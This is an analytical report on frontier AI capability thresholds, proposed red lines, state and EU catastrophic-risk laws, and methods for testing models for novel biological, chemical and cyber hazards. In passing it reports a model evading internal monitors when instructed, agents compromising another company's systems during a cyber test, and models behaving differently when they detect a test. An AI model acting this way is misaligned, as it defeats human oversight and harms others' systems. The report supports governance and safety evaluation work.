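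OpenAI was less cautious about novel biological threats than about known ones. It decided that Astra was not Critical in biology because the model fell short on all four of its new tests. These tests are proxies, such as predicting how changes to a harmless human protein affect its function. OpenAI describes the cut-offs for three of them as difficult to set, and it chose those cut-offs partly by surveying 14 outside experts. Astra missed most of the cut-offs by a wide margin, so the decision is probably right. But OpenAI also uses its biology tests to judge chemical ability, because biological threats are potentially more severe. That explains why it tests biology first, but it isn't evidence that a model that is poor at predicting protein function is also poor at designing poisons.

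### The "Critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it rated Astra Critical, a first for one of its models, and it released the model two days later.

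OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file. In a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control. When OpenAI tested it on 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws, Astra also found and used two more that nobody had disclosed.

OpenAI had built that test because an older one could not distinguish discovering a new flaw from remembering a known one. Astra scored 100 percent on the older test, which uses published flaws. But OpenAI reported that in one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it remembered.

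In cybersecurity, a company can establish that a model has produced something both new and dangerous. Testers can run an exploit on an isolated computer to see whether it works, and the software's makers can say whether they already knew about the flaw. There is no comparably safe way to test a new poison or pathogen. This is probably the main reason OpenAI could give a firm answer on novel cyberattacks but had to rely on proxies for novel biology.

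Even so, the published evidence does not quite match the wording of the threshold, which requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" critical systems. OpenAI described attacks on a few systems, and its plain-language summary of the threshold leaves out the severity levels. The company may have had other results that it did not publish. Either way, it was right to interpret the threshold broadly, because waiting for proof on every point would have been reckless.

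The "Critical" rating affected the release less than a reader might expect. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In practice, it worked out many of the safeguards in the same weeks it was preparing the release. It delayed parts of Astra's development, but some of the delay followed from an earlier incident in which OpenAI agents running a cyber test compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks afterwards.

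OpenAI released Astra but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In tests with prompts designed to defeat its safety training, the model refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor and that it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to. Crossing this kind of capability threshold changes the conditions for releasing a model rather than ruling out release, as a red line would, and the company decides whether it has met those conditions.

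### Reasons to have thresholds at all

Capability thresholds require a company to look for danger before anyone has been hurt. A developer can test a model's abilities months before release, when there are no users' purposes to judge. With thresholds, the developer also doesn't have to guess what each of millions of people intends.

A written threshold is also harder to ignore than a general promise to be careful. OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, long before it had a model like Astra, so it chose its warning signs without a finished model waiting for release. Anthropic says its own policy was a "forcing function" for safety work. Nobody can know what either company would have done without a framework, since both also have commercial reasons to avoid a disaster. But when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating, outsiders could look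 up what that was supposed to entail.

### Who judges, and who can change the rules

The terms "meaningful", "significantly" and "highly dangerous" require a great deal of judgement. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The Chemical Weapons Convention is not much more exact about most chemicals. It limits each member to a total of one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, but for other chemicals it requires only that the quantity fit the permitted purpose. The bigger difference is who applies the terms. When a state claims a permitted purpose, other states can dispute it at the OPCW. At OpenAI, an internal group assesses the test results and recommends what to do, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

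Outsiders can check only what the companies publish. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that the model probably did not cross the threshold for novel weapons. But it objects that the finding may have rested on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. It also objects that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks.

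Companies can also fail to apply safeguards that they have already decided they need. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on about 133 million conversations between its contractors and its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are a less worrying group than the general public, and Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its own risk report.

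The companies can also rewrite the thresholds. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Frequent revision is useful when the technology changes this fast, but it also lets a company move a threshold just as its models approach it.

In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs", according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel weapons and said the purpose was "to better track the threat model of concern". The current threshold depends on whether a model can replace scarce experts, and thezvi objects that this ignores other ways a model could help. The change matters for Mythos 5, which Anthropic assessed after the revision, because a model that can "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers sounds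 much closer to the 2025 threshold than to the current one. There is no evidence that Anthropic changed the wording to get that result, but a company that wanted that result could have made the same change.

Anthropic also weakened the link between thresholds and action in February 2026. It had previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company now promises some protections unconditionally, including at least its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone. It argues that if careful companies paused, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

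OpenAI has a similar clause. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own, as long as it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remains more protective than the rival. Many states that joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol similarly reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Such clauses are reasonable for each company on its own, but they allow the least careful developer to lower the standard for the others.

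### Specialised models

A company's framework binds only that company. MegaSyn came from a small drug-discovery firm, and the researchers who tested DNA screening used open-source design tools. The twelve policies that METR compares do not apply to such software unless one of those companies made it. A specialised model would also look harmless in many of the companies' tests because it cannot answer a novice's questions about laboratory work. It may still be better than any chatbot at designing a molecule or protein.

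OpenAI has begun to consider the two kinds of model together. In one biology test, it gave Astra several specialised biological models to use as tools. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, asked a version of Astra that does not refuse requests to rebuild biological AI models from published papers. OpenAI reports that the models Astra rebuilt reached 83 percent of the originals' performance, compared with 69 percent for those rebuilt by GPT-5.6 Sol. Users may therefore soon be able to recreate specialised biological software without the skill to build it themselves.

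Responsibility is harder to divide when two models contribute to the same harm. If someone uses a free design tool to find a new poison and a general-purpose model to help make it, each developer could truthfully report that its own model had not crossed any threshold.

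## AI red lines and statutory definitions of catastrophic risk

When a model crosses a company's capability threshold, the company adds safeguards and can then release it. A red line forbids something outright, so its drafters must define in advance exactly what is forbidden and cannot leave the hard questions to a later decision about safeguards.

Campaigners and legislators have tried to forbid four kinds of thing: uses (what people do with AI), outcomes (such as a certain number of deaths), behaviours (what an AI system does), and abilities (what a system could do, whether or not it ever does). The examples below come from the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, and New York's RAISE Act as the state legislature first passed it in 2025.

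| The rule forbids | Example | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A use | Delegating the authority to launch nuclear weapons to an AI system | Global Call |
| An outcome | Releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | RAISE Act, first version |
| A behaviour | An AI system taking actions to "unduly increase its power and influence" | IDAIS |
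| An ability | Deploying a model that is capable of hidden communication with other AI systems | The Future Society |

Few proposals separate what a system does from what it can do. The Global Call describes red lines as prohibitions on "uses or behaviors", but explains behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", which is an ability. The difference matters to developers because a model sitting unused on a company's servers can violate a rule on ability, while a rule on behaviour is broken only when a system misbehaves. Official terminology offers little help. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an OECD account of an expert meeting, notes that the various kinds of AI threshold have no universally accepted definitions.

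### The Beijing statement

In March 2024, leading AI scientists met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao were among those who called for red lines, according to the organisers' *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The scientists proposed five red lines, on self-replication or self-improvement, power seeking, weapons, cyberattacks and deception, and planned to add more at later meetings.

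Their red line on weapons forbids AI systems to "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate either the biological or the chemical weapons convention. Because the Chemical Weapons Convention includes the general purpose criterion, the red line covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. It also covers small attacks. Poisoning Navalny breached the treaty, though few people would call the toxin found in his body a weapon of mass destruction.

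The statement is loosely worded, though. Only states can breach the Convention, so the phrase about violating it presumably means that no AI system should do, or help anyone do, what the Convention forbids states to do. On that reading, the part about the conventions depends on the purpose of the work, but the part about weapons of mass destruction does not. Suppose a model helped a defence laboratory work out which new nerve agents its gas masks must stop. The model would also increase the laboratory's ability to design such agents, and the statement has no exception for protective work. The statement also mentions only the design of these weapons, although making and delivering them are often harder.

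The scientists wanted developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems would not cross a red line, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Anthropic's conclusion, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons would hardly meet this demanding standard. The red line on deception protects this process by forbidding systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could cross the other four red lines.

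*Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, by Zeng, Guan and colleagues, argues that the five red lines seem "somewhat ad hoc" and lack a theory to explain and justify the choice. It accepts that the statement was a first step, and argues that a framework would make the red lines easier to revise as the technology changes. The criticism applies better to the red line on power seeking, where no one has settled what "unduly" means, than to the one on weapons, which uses a definition that diplomats took decades to work out.

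### The Global Call and its deadline

The Global Call for AI Red Lines began in September 2025 at the United Nations General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Ahmet Üzümcü, a former Director-General of the OPCW. It asks governments to agree on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026.

The organisers endorse no particular red lines but give examples. One would forbid deploying an AI system that breaches the biological or chemical weapons treaty, or that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction. Unlike the Beijing statement, this example sets no minimum amount of help, so it might forbid a good AI chemistry tutor. But it covers only deployment, so a company could still build a system designed for making weapons and keep it. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this gap for chemical weapons by banning their development as well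 as their use.

The cyberattack example handles unforeseen cases better. It covers the uncontrolled release of AI agents "capable of disrupting critical infrastructure" and then names three kinds of attack that this includes "at minimum". The list makes the rule clearer without limiting it, much as the schedules do for chemical weapons. But one of the three is finding and exploiting unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. A model could therefore cross the line without changing, for example if a software company laid off its security team, and its developer would have no warning.

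The campaign's organisers suggest that by the end of 2026 the General Assembly could pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states could announce the start of talks. Either step would fall short of the campaign's demand, because it would begin work on an agreement without providing enforcement. By early December 2026, governments had produced several declarations, but the main ones contained no list of prohibitions.

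On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Crossing a threshold would thus lead to a meeting, which is weaker than a prohibition but would give governments a forum for disputes that companies now settle internally.

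The next day, US President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Earlier that month, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had urged governments to adopt red lines, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026).

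On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The signatories promised common evaluation methods, focused on loss of control and on misuse for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Developers also promised to build mechanisms for shutting down their models. This comes close to one of the Global Call's examples, a ban on systems that nobody can switch off, but the signatories did not forbid systems that lack such mechanisms.

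The French Center for AI Safety, which helps run the Global Call, complained that the declaration was too weak. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Even if countries meet that timeline, the framework will come almost a year after the campaign's deadline. The last big meeting on The Future Society's calendar for 2026 is the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, which the United States is hosting.

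It is hard to tell how much of this activity the campaign caused, because serious AI incidents also alarmed governments in the same months. The organisers report that the same six areas of risk came up at each of their workshops, including help with weapons, loss of control and offensive cyber capabilities, which suggests some agreement about which risks to address. Governments have found it much harder to agree on the wording of prohibitions.

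### Forbidding the output

The Future Society, which runs the Global Call with the French centre, brought together 76 experts from 16 countries in London in December 2025 to discuss how the red lines might be worded. Its report presents ideas that gained notable support, but they don't represent a consensus.

The experts discussed forbidding AI systems from giving any answer that could help malicious people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. To enforce this, developers could stop models from generating formulas, molecular structures or protein sequences usable to make "known or novel CBRN agents". Including novel agents directly addresses the problem of unlisted agents.

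However, this safeguard resembles the treaty's definition of a toxic chemical without the exception for permitted purposes. Someone could use the formula for chlorine, or for many ordinary industrial precursors, to make a chemical weapon. A developer who applied the rule literally would block much of the content of a chemistry textbook, and a drug company could not use a model like MegaSyn for its normal work. In practice, the developer would have to decide without guidance from the rule which outputs were dangerous enough to block.

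Several participants preferred to rely on the existing biological, chemical and nuclear treaties. They thought new negotiations might fail or produce something weaker, and suggested asking courts to apply the old prohibitions to AI. Like the reference in the Beijing statement, this approach has the advantage that the general purpose criterion comes with the treaty. But it is hard to predict how courts will interpret the criterion. In Carol Anne Bond's case, the US Supreme Court read the American version narrowly because the broad reading led to absurd results, and a judge might do the same in a case about software.

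The experts' discussion of human rights included a proposal to reject "intent-based justifications" for collecting large amounts of personal data, because companies could too easily use them to get around people's rights. Russia's argument that each state may define law enforcement for itself shows that this worry is reasonable. An exception for good purposes therefore needs someone other than the user to judge the purpose.

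The report also recommends using AI incidents to identify where new red lines are needed, since nobody can list every unacceptable outcome in advance. This would help keep the rules up to date, but red lines added this way would come only after someone had been harmed. Novichok agents were likewise added to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules after the Salisbury poisonings.

### Catastrophic risk in American state law

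American legislators have mostly avoided red lines. Their laws define catastrophic risk and require the largest developers to explain how they manage it. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union uses a broader definition.

| Law | Term | Minimum harm | How the harm comes about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | A model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades control |
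| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | Critical harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | Someone creates or uses a CBRN weapon, or a model commits a serious crime without meaningful human intervention |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Catastrophic risk | Essentially California's | Essentially California's |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Systemic risk | No figure | Four named risks, and any others that the developer identifies |

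The first version of New York's law banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a red line defined by outcome. The amended law drops that ban and, like California's, focuses on published safety frameworks and incident reports. Its deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

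California's definition covers new poisons because it refers to chemical weapons in general and has no list of agents. A model that gave expert-level help with an unscheduled compound would qualify if the likely harm were large enough. The law excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exception might cover a model that repeated the structures in Mirzayanov's book on Novichoks, but it could not cover one that invented a nerve agent.

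The definition covers new kinds of weapon less reliably. If a terrorist used a model to plan the destruction of a dam, no CBRN weapon would be involved, and the terrorist's own part in the plan would probably count as meaningful human oversight. The plan would then fall outside the definition even if it threatened thousands of people. The same gap may exist for a cyberattack that a human directs at every stage, even if it causes a billion dollars of damage, which is the sort of harm the law otherwise covers.

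The casualty threshold would have excluded several of the attacks described earlier. The sarin attack on Ghouta, which killed roughly 1,400 people, far exceeds it. Douma, where investigators could name 43 dead, would reach it only with enough serious injuries. Salisbury and Amesbury fall well below it even when combined. Because the law counts casualties from a single incident, hundreds of chlorine attacks that each killed a few people would not qualify, whatever their combined toll. However, the definition concerns foreseeable risk, not actual harm, so a model that could help make enough nerve agent to poison a crowd would still qualify even if its first user poisoned only one person.

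These limits are easier to defend in a disclosure law than in a weapons ban. In California, they only determine which dangers the largest AI companies must plan for and report. Smaller attacks are still illegal, and prosecutors can still charge a poisoner with murder. The limits would do more damage in an international red line, because governments might take "catastrophic" to mean that anything smaller was tolerable.

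The laws also apply only to certain developers. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Computing power is a poor proxy for the danger of specialised tools. MegaSyn, for example, ran on a 2015 Mac and would fall far below the threshold. The Institute for Law & AI's page *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* uses the term "governance misspecification problem" for rules that fail because a proxy stops working, through careless drafting or unforeseen technological developments. The Future Society's experts also expected the proxy to weaken as developers learn to get more ability from less computing power.

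California law requires a state department to review each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It does not require the same review of the definition of catastrophic risk, which may not cover an unforeseen weapon.

Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audit requirement does not widen any definition, but it gives outside auditors a reason to read the definitions.

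### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has its own red lines, all of which ban particular uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. For powerful general-purpose models, it relies on the idea of systemic risk, which it defines without setting a minimum number of deaths. Systemic risk covers large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, provided that the risk comes from the abilities of the most advanced models.

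Companies may sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories must always assess four risks: CBRN attacks and accidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks. Like the chemicals listed in the Convention's schedules, the four named risks always receive attention but do not limit the definition. A plan to destroy a dam with a model's help could fall under this definition, though it could fall outside California's.

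The code's entry on CBRN weapons also covers more than help to novices. It includes models that lower the barriers to entry and models that significantly increase the impact malicious people could achieve. It would therefore cover a model that helped an expert find a deadlier unscheduled agent.

The EU's code is much less definite about when a company must stop. Each company must define its own measurable tiers of risk and decide which level it will accept, and it may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. The EU's definition is broad, and the company sets the limit within it, subject to the regulator's scrutiny. Under similar rules, a chemical company would propose its own limit on nerve agent.

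### A ban on precursor traits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a very different bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in the US Congress in September 2026. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems with any listed "precursor" trait, and would pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it.

The Reason article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) objects that the bill would cover AI systems that already exist. That is not always a fault in a ban, since the Chemical Weapons Convention required members to destroy weapons they already had. But mustard gas had almost no use except as a weapon, whereas people use today's AI systems mostly for harmless work. The objection is therefore strong if the bill's traits are a poor guide to superintelligence, and weaker if they mark the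 last point at which development can safely stop.

Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in December, Newsweek reported. For someone who takes that view, the reason to list precursors is that they make the law broad. If lawmakers wait until a system is superintelligent, they may no longer be able to enforce anything, so the law has to apply earlier and will inevitably cover some systems that would never have become dangerous. The Convention's negotiators reasoned similarly when they put precursor chemicals on the schedules. They could make the schedules broad because a factory may still use most of those chemicals for peaceful purposes. An AI system has a trait regardless of its owner's purpose, so a ban on traits also covers peaceful systems unless it contains exceptions.

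A list of traits can also miss some routes to superintelligence. It may describe only the route that people expected in 2026, and a developer who found another would not break the law until it had built superintelligence. The bill, already too broad for today's systems, would then be too narrow for future ones.

In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), was a priority for the next Congress. The Beijing statement had a similar red line. A ban on a single behaviour is easier to explain to voters than one based on a list of traits, but the limit is hard to set. The Future Society's experts pointed out that developers already use AI systems to train and improve other AI systems, so any limit on the amount of such use would be contentious. The Beijing statement avoided setting an amount by requiring human "approval and assistance". Under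 that rule, a person may still approve each step without seriously examining any of them, a danger the London experts raised in connection with military AI.

### Coverage, warning and checking

Rules based on purpose or on broad categories of harm cover new weapons best. References to the weapons conventions cover new poisons of any kind, and the EU's definition extends to harms outside CBRN. California's law sets a casualty threshold, but the harm must also come about in one of the listed ways. Without that list, the law would cover every large disaster to which a model materially contributed, including some that no developer could have planned for.

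Broad rules give developers less warning of what the law requires. Numerical thresholds are more precise, but they help less before an event than after it. A court can count 51 victims after the fact, while a developer has to estimate whether an unreleased model creates a "foreseeable and material" risk of 51 victims, and two competent teams could easily disagree. This uncertainty is tolerable in California because the law mainly requires developers to publish a plan and fines them for violations. A law that bans systems outright should define what is prohibited much more exactly, especially if it punishes people for building them.

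Lists of forbidden traits could give the best warning if each trait came with a test. Without a test, a developer has to guess whether gradual improvements have given a model a forbidden trait, and is no better off than with a broad definition.

The main advantage of rules on ability is that officials can check compliance before anyone gets hurt. Testers can examine a model before release, whereas uses and outcomes usually come afterwards. To assess the risk of manipulation, the London experts suggested comparing what people achieve alone, what they achieve with a model's help, and what the model achieves by itself. They also wanted governments to license independent organisations to check models against official safety requirements, and warned that red lines could become "purely symbolic" without technical verification. But they noted that some models behave differently when they detect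 a test. Rules on behaviour are especially vulnerable to this, because a model that behaves well in a test may not do so after release.

A red line that borrows the Convention's definition still needs a way to check whether a model complies. An inspector can at least compare a tonne of chlorine with the amount a town needs to treat its water, but the Convention offers no equivalent measure for a model that has many users and no single purpose. The red line therefore needs a second rule that testers can apply before release, such as a limit on how much a model may help someone make a weapon. This test will miss some dangers that the red line forbids, so it should not replace the definition.

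## Testing whether a model can produce something new and dangerous

To check a model against a red line or a capability threshold before release, testers need a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. They can compare its answers about known poisons with toxicologists' findings, but the only sure way to check an answer about a poison nobody has made is to make the substance and find out what it does.

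Making a new toxic chemical to test a model could kill the chemists, and other people might not accept it as the protective work that the Chemical Weapons Convention permits. A new pathogen could also escape by accident and spread far beyond the laboratory. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) reports that such risks led the US government to ask for "peaceful proxy" tests, in which a harmless task stands in for a dangerous one.

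Testers have several substitutes, which differ mainly in where the right answers come from.

| Test | Where the right answers come from | What it leaves unconfirmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about known agents | Published research and experts' experience | Whether the model can go beyond what is known |
| Trials of people with and without a model | Whether people complete a known task | Whether the model would help with an unknown one |
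| Rediscovery | Known hazards that the developer kept out of the training data | Whether the model's other designs are dangerous |
| Harmless stand-ins | Laboratory results on safe materials | Whether the skill carries over to dangerous ones |
| Graded plans | Experts' opinions | Whether the plan would work |
| Tests of design tools for particular abilities | Mostly existing experimental data | Whether the tool's new designs work |

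None of these tests confirms a hazard that is both new and dangerous, so any conclusion about such a hazard is an inference.

### Questions about known agents

Question sets are the cheapest way to test a model. Experts write problems about laboratory work with known organisms or chemicals, and testers count the model's correct answers. Models now do extremely well on these tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model of 2025 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of practical virology, even in the experts' own specialities.

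A low score on such a test is fairly reassuring, but a high score is hard to interpret because the model may be remembering the answers. *AI and biological risk*, an analysis posted on the Alignment Forum, notes that leaked data let Claude Opus 4 answer some computational biology tasks from memory, which inflated its scores. Memory helps much less when the task is to design something that has never existed.

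Knowing about existing hazards also seems quite separate from being able to create new ones, since GPT-6 Astra did well on OpenAI's tests of laboratory knowledge but poorly on its tests for novel biological threats.

### Trials with people

To measure uplift, or how much a model helps a person, researchers give the same tasks to people who have a model and people who have only the internet, and compare the results. A model's own score does not show this difference.

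Zhang and colleagues did this with 57 novices and eight sets of biology problems that people could solve at a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores, though the experts were at somewhat of a disadvantage because they had only the internet and 15 to 30 minutes per question.

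The largest trial in a real laboratory had a much less dramatic result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to work with or without AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and assessed the results without knowing who had a model.

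Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent). Experts had predicted 27 percent, and professional forecasters had predicted 12 percent.

This result does not show that the models were useless, because so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further before they failed, and did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

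The two trials used models of the same generation, so the gap between 4.16 and 1.4 probably reflects the difference between solving a problem on a screen and doing it by hand, although the figures measure different things and are not strictly comparable. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show what a healthy cell culture looks like. Anyone who judged the danger from the computer-based trial alone would probably have overestimated it.

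The evidence has improved since *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, described research on the subject as early-stage and often speculative. Some earlier trials had only 8 to 10 participants. But these two trials still leave out the people most likely to create something new. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the laboratory trial, says in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI may lower the barriers for people without expertise and may also help sophisticated people develop more advanced threats. A trial with novices measures only the first effect. Neither trial involved chemical weapons, so they provide little evidence about whether AI would help a chemist who wants an unscheduled poison.

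### Rediscovery

A rediscovery test comes closer to measuring invention. The developer chooses a family of hazards that scientists already understand, removes information about it and its close relatives from the training data, and trains the model on what is left. Testers then ask the model for designs and check whether the removed hazards are among them. The hazards are new to the model, but because scientists already understand them, testers can check the designs without making anything.

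MegaSyn passed an easy version of this test by accident when it generated VX.

Removing the data is feasible for a specialised model with a carefully chosen training set. Pannu and colleagues mention excluding dangerous data as a possible safeguard, so a rediscovery test could also show whether that safeguard works. Removing the data is much harder for a general-purpose model, because information about a nerve agent also appears in patents, textbooks, court records and news reports. If the developer misses some of it, the testers will mistake something the model remembered for something it discovered.

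Testers can avoid this problem by using hazards that became public after the model's training ended. OpenAI did so when it tested Astra on recently disclosed software flaws. This works for software because researchers publish new flaws every day, but new families of nerve agent become public very rarely.

Scoring is also a problem because the answer key covers only the hazards that the testers withheld. If a model proposes 1,000 molecules and three match withheld agents, the testers record three successes, but the other 997 could all be harmless or could include 50 poisons that nobody has made. The score is therefore a minimum count of the dangerous molecules the model proposed. A model that scores zero may still have found a different and equally deadly family of molecules.

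### Harmless stand-ins and graded plans

With a stand-in task, scientists can make the model's new designs and test whether they work. For example, they might ask the model to redesign a harmless protein, as researchers did to study DNA screening, and then measure whether the new version still functions.

It is hard to know whether success with the harmless protein predicts success with a toxin. The overlap in underlying skills is some reason to think it does. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* points out that a model that designs antibodies against influenza could also help someone make a virus bind better to human cells. But toxins and viruses have their own complications, and testers will get false alarms if the stand-in is too easy and false reassurance if it is too hard. They could check a stand-in by seeing whether models that do well on it also do well on questions about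 known hazards, but they cannot run this check for unknown hazards.

Experts can also read a model's plan for a weapon and judge whether it would work. This method can assess a new idea directly, including the steps after design, such as production and delivery. Anthropic described a trial in the report it published with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, in which biologists with doctorates wrote laboratory protocols. Those with a model scored 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet scored 0.37, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

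That is worrying evidence of uplift for experts, although it comes from written work, where the trials with novices found the largest effects. Grading also becomes less reliable as the idea becomes more original. Experts can easily spot a mistake in a familiar procedure, but they may think a new one is wrong because it is unfamiliar, or miss its flaws because nobody has discovered them yet.

Estimating deaths from any of these results requires more guesswork. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates how many people a year might die in epidemics started by lone attackers, using the judgments of its author, six subject experts and five skilled forecasters. It presents the estimates as a demonstration of method and says the underlying evidence needs to improve.

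### Red flags in biological design tools

Most of these tests suit chatbots, but many biological design tools cannot answer questions in English, so testers have to give them computational tasks instead.

Pannu and colleagues argue that such tests should look for dangerous abilities rather than knowledge of particular pathogens. Lists of pathogens have clear boundaries, which makes rules easy to follow, but they omit new threats and so can create false confidence. The Convention's drafters adopted the general purpose criterion for much the same reason.

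Pannu and colleagues start from the types of experiment that US policy already treats as risky, rather than from a list of pathogens. They match each type with something an AI model might do, such as designing a new toxin, making a pathogen spread more easily or helping it evade existing immunity. If a tool shows one of these abilities, the developer should respond in a way it has chosen in advance, such as restricting access, even if testers have not proved that anyone could build a weapon with the tool.

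When the paper appeared in May 2025, scientists had fully demonstrated only one of the abilities in its table, the design of viral variants that evade immunity. Researchers had explored the design of more toxic molecules only on computers. The paper gives priority to abilities that could cause a pandemic. That is sensible if testers have limited time, but it makes chemical weapons a lower priority.

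The table describes abilities in general terms, so someone still has to turn each one into a test. For Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, testers adapted ProteinGym, an existing set of tasks for biological models. Reusing such tasks is cheap and safe. But existing experimental data can only confirm predictions about things scientists have already made, so testers again lack the data to check predictions about an entirely new design. A list of abilities can also be incomplete, although it should go out of date more slowly than a list of organisms.

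### Software, where testers can check the result

With software, testers do not need to know the answer in advance. They can set a goal, such as taking control of a protected machine on an isolated network, and count a success even if the model uses a method nobody had thought of. The chemical equivalent would be to ask the model for a lethal substance and then check whether it kills.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a test of this kind on 1 December 2026. The test used a network, Zero Energy, that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. An American security company helped build the network. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says AISI had security specialists review the design and deliberately planted no route into the network. The models had to gain administrative control of the network's research systems without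 human help.

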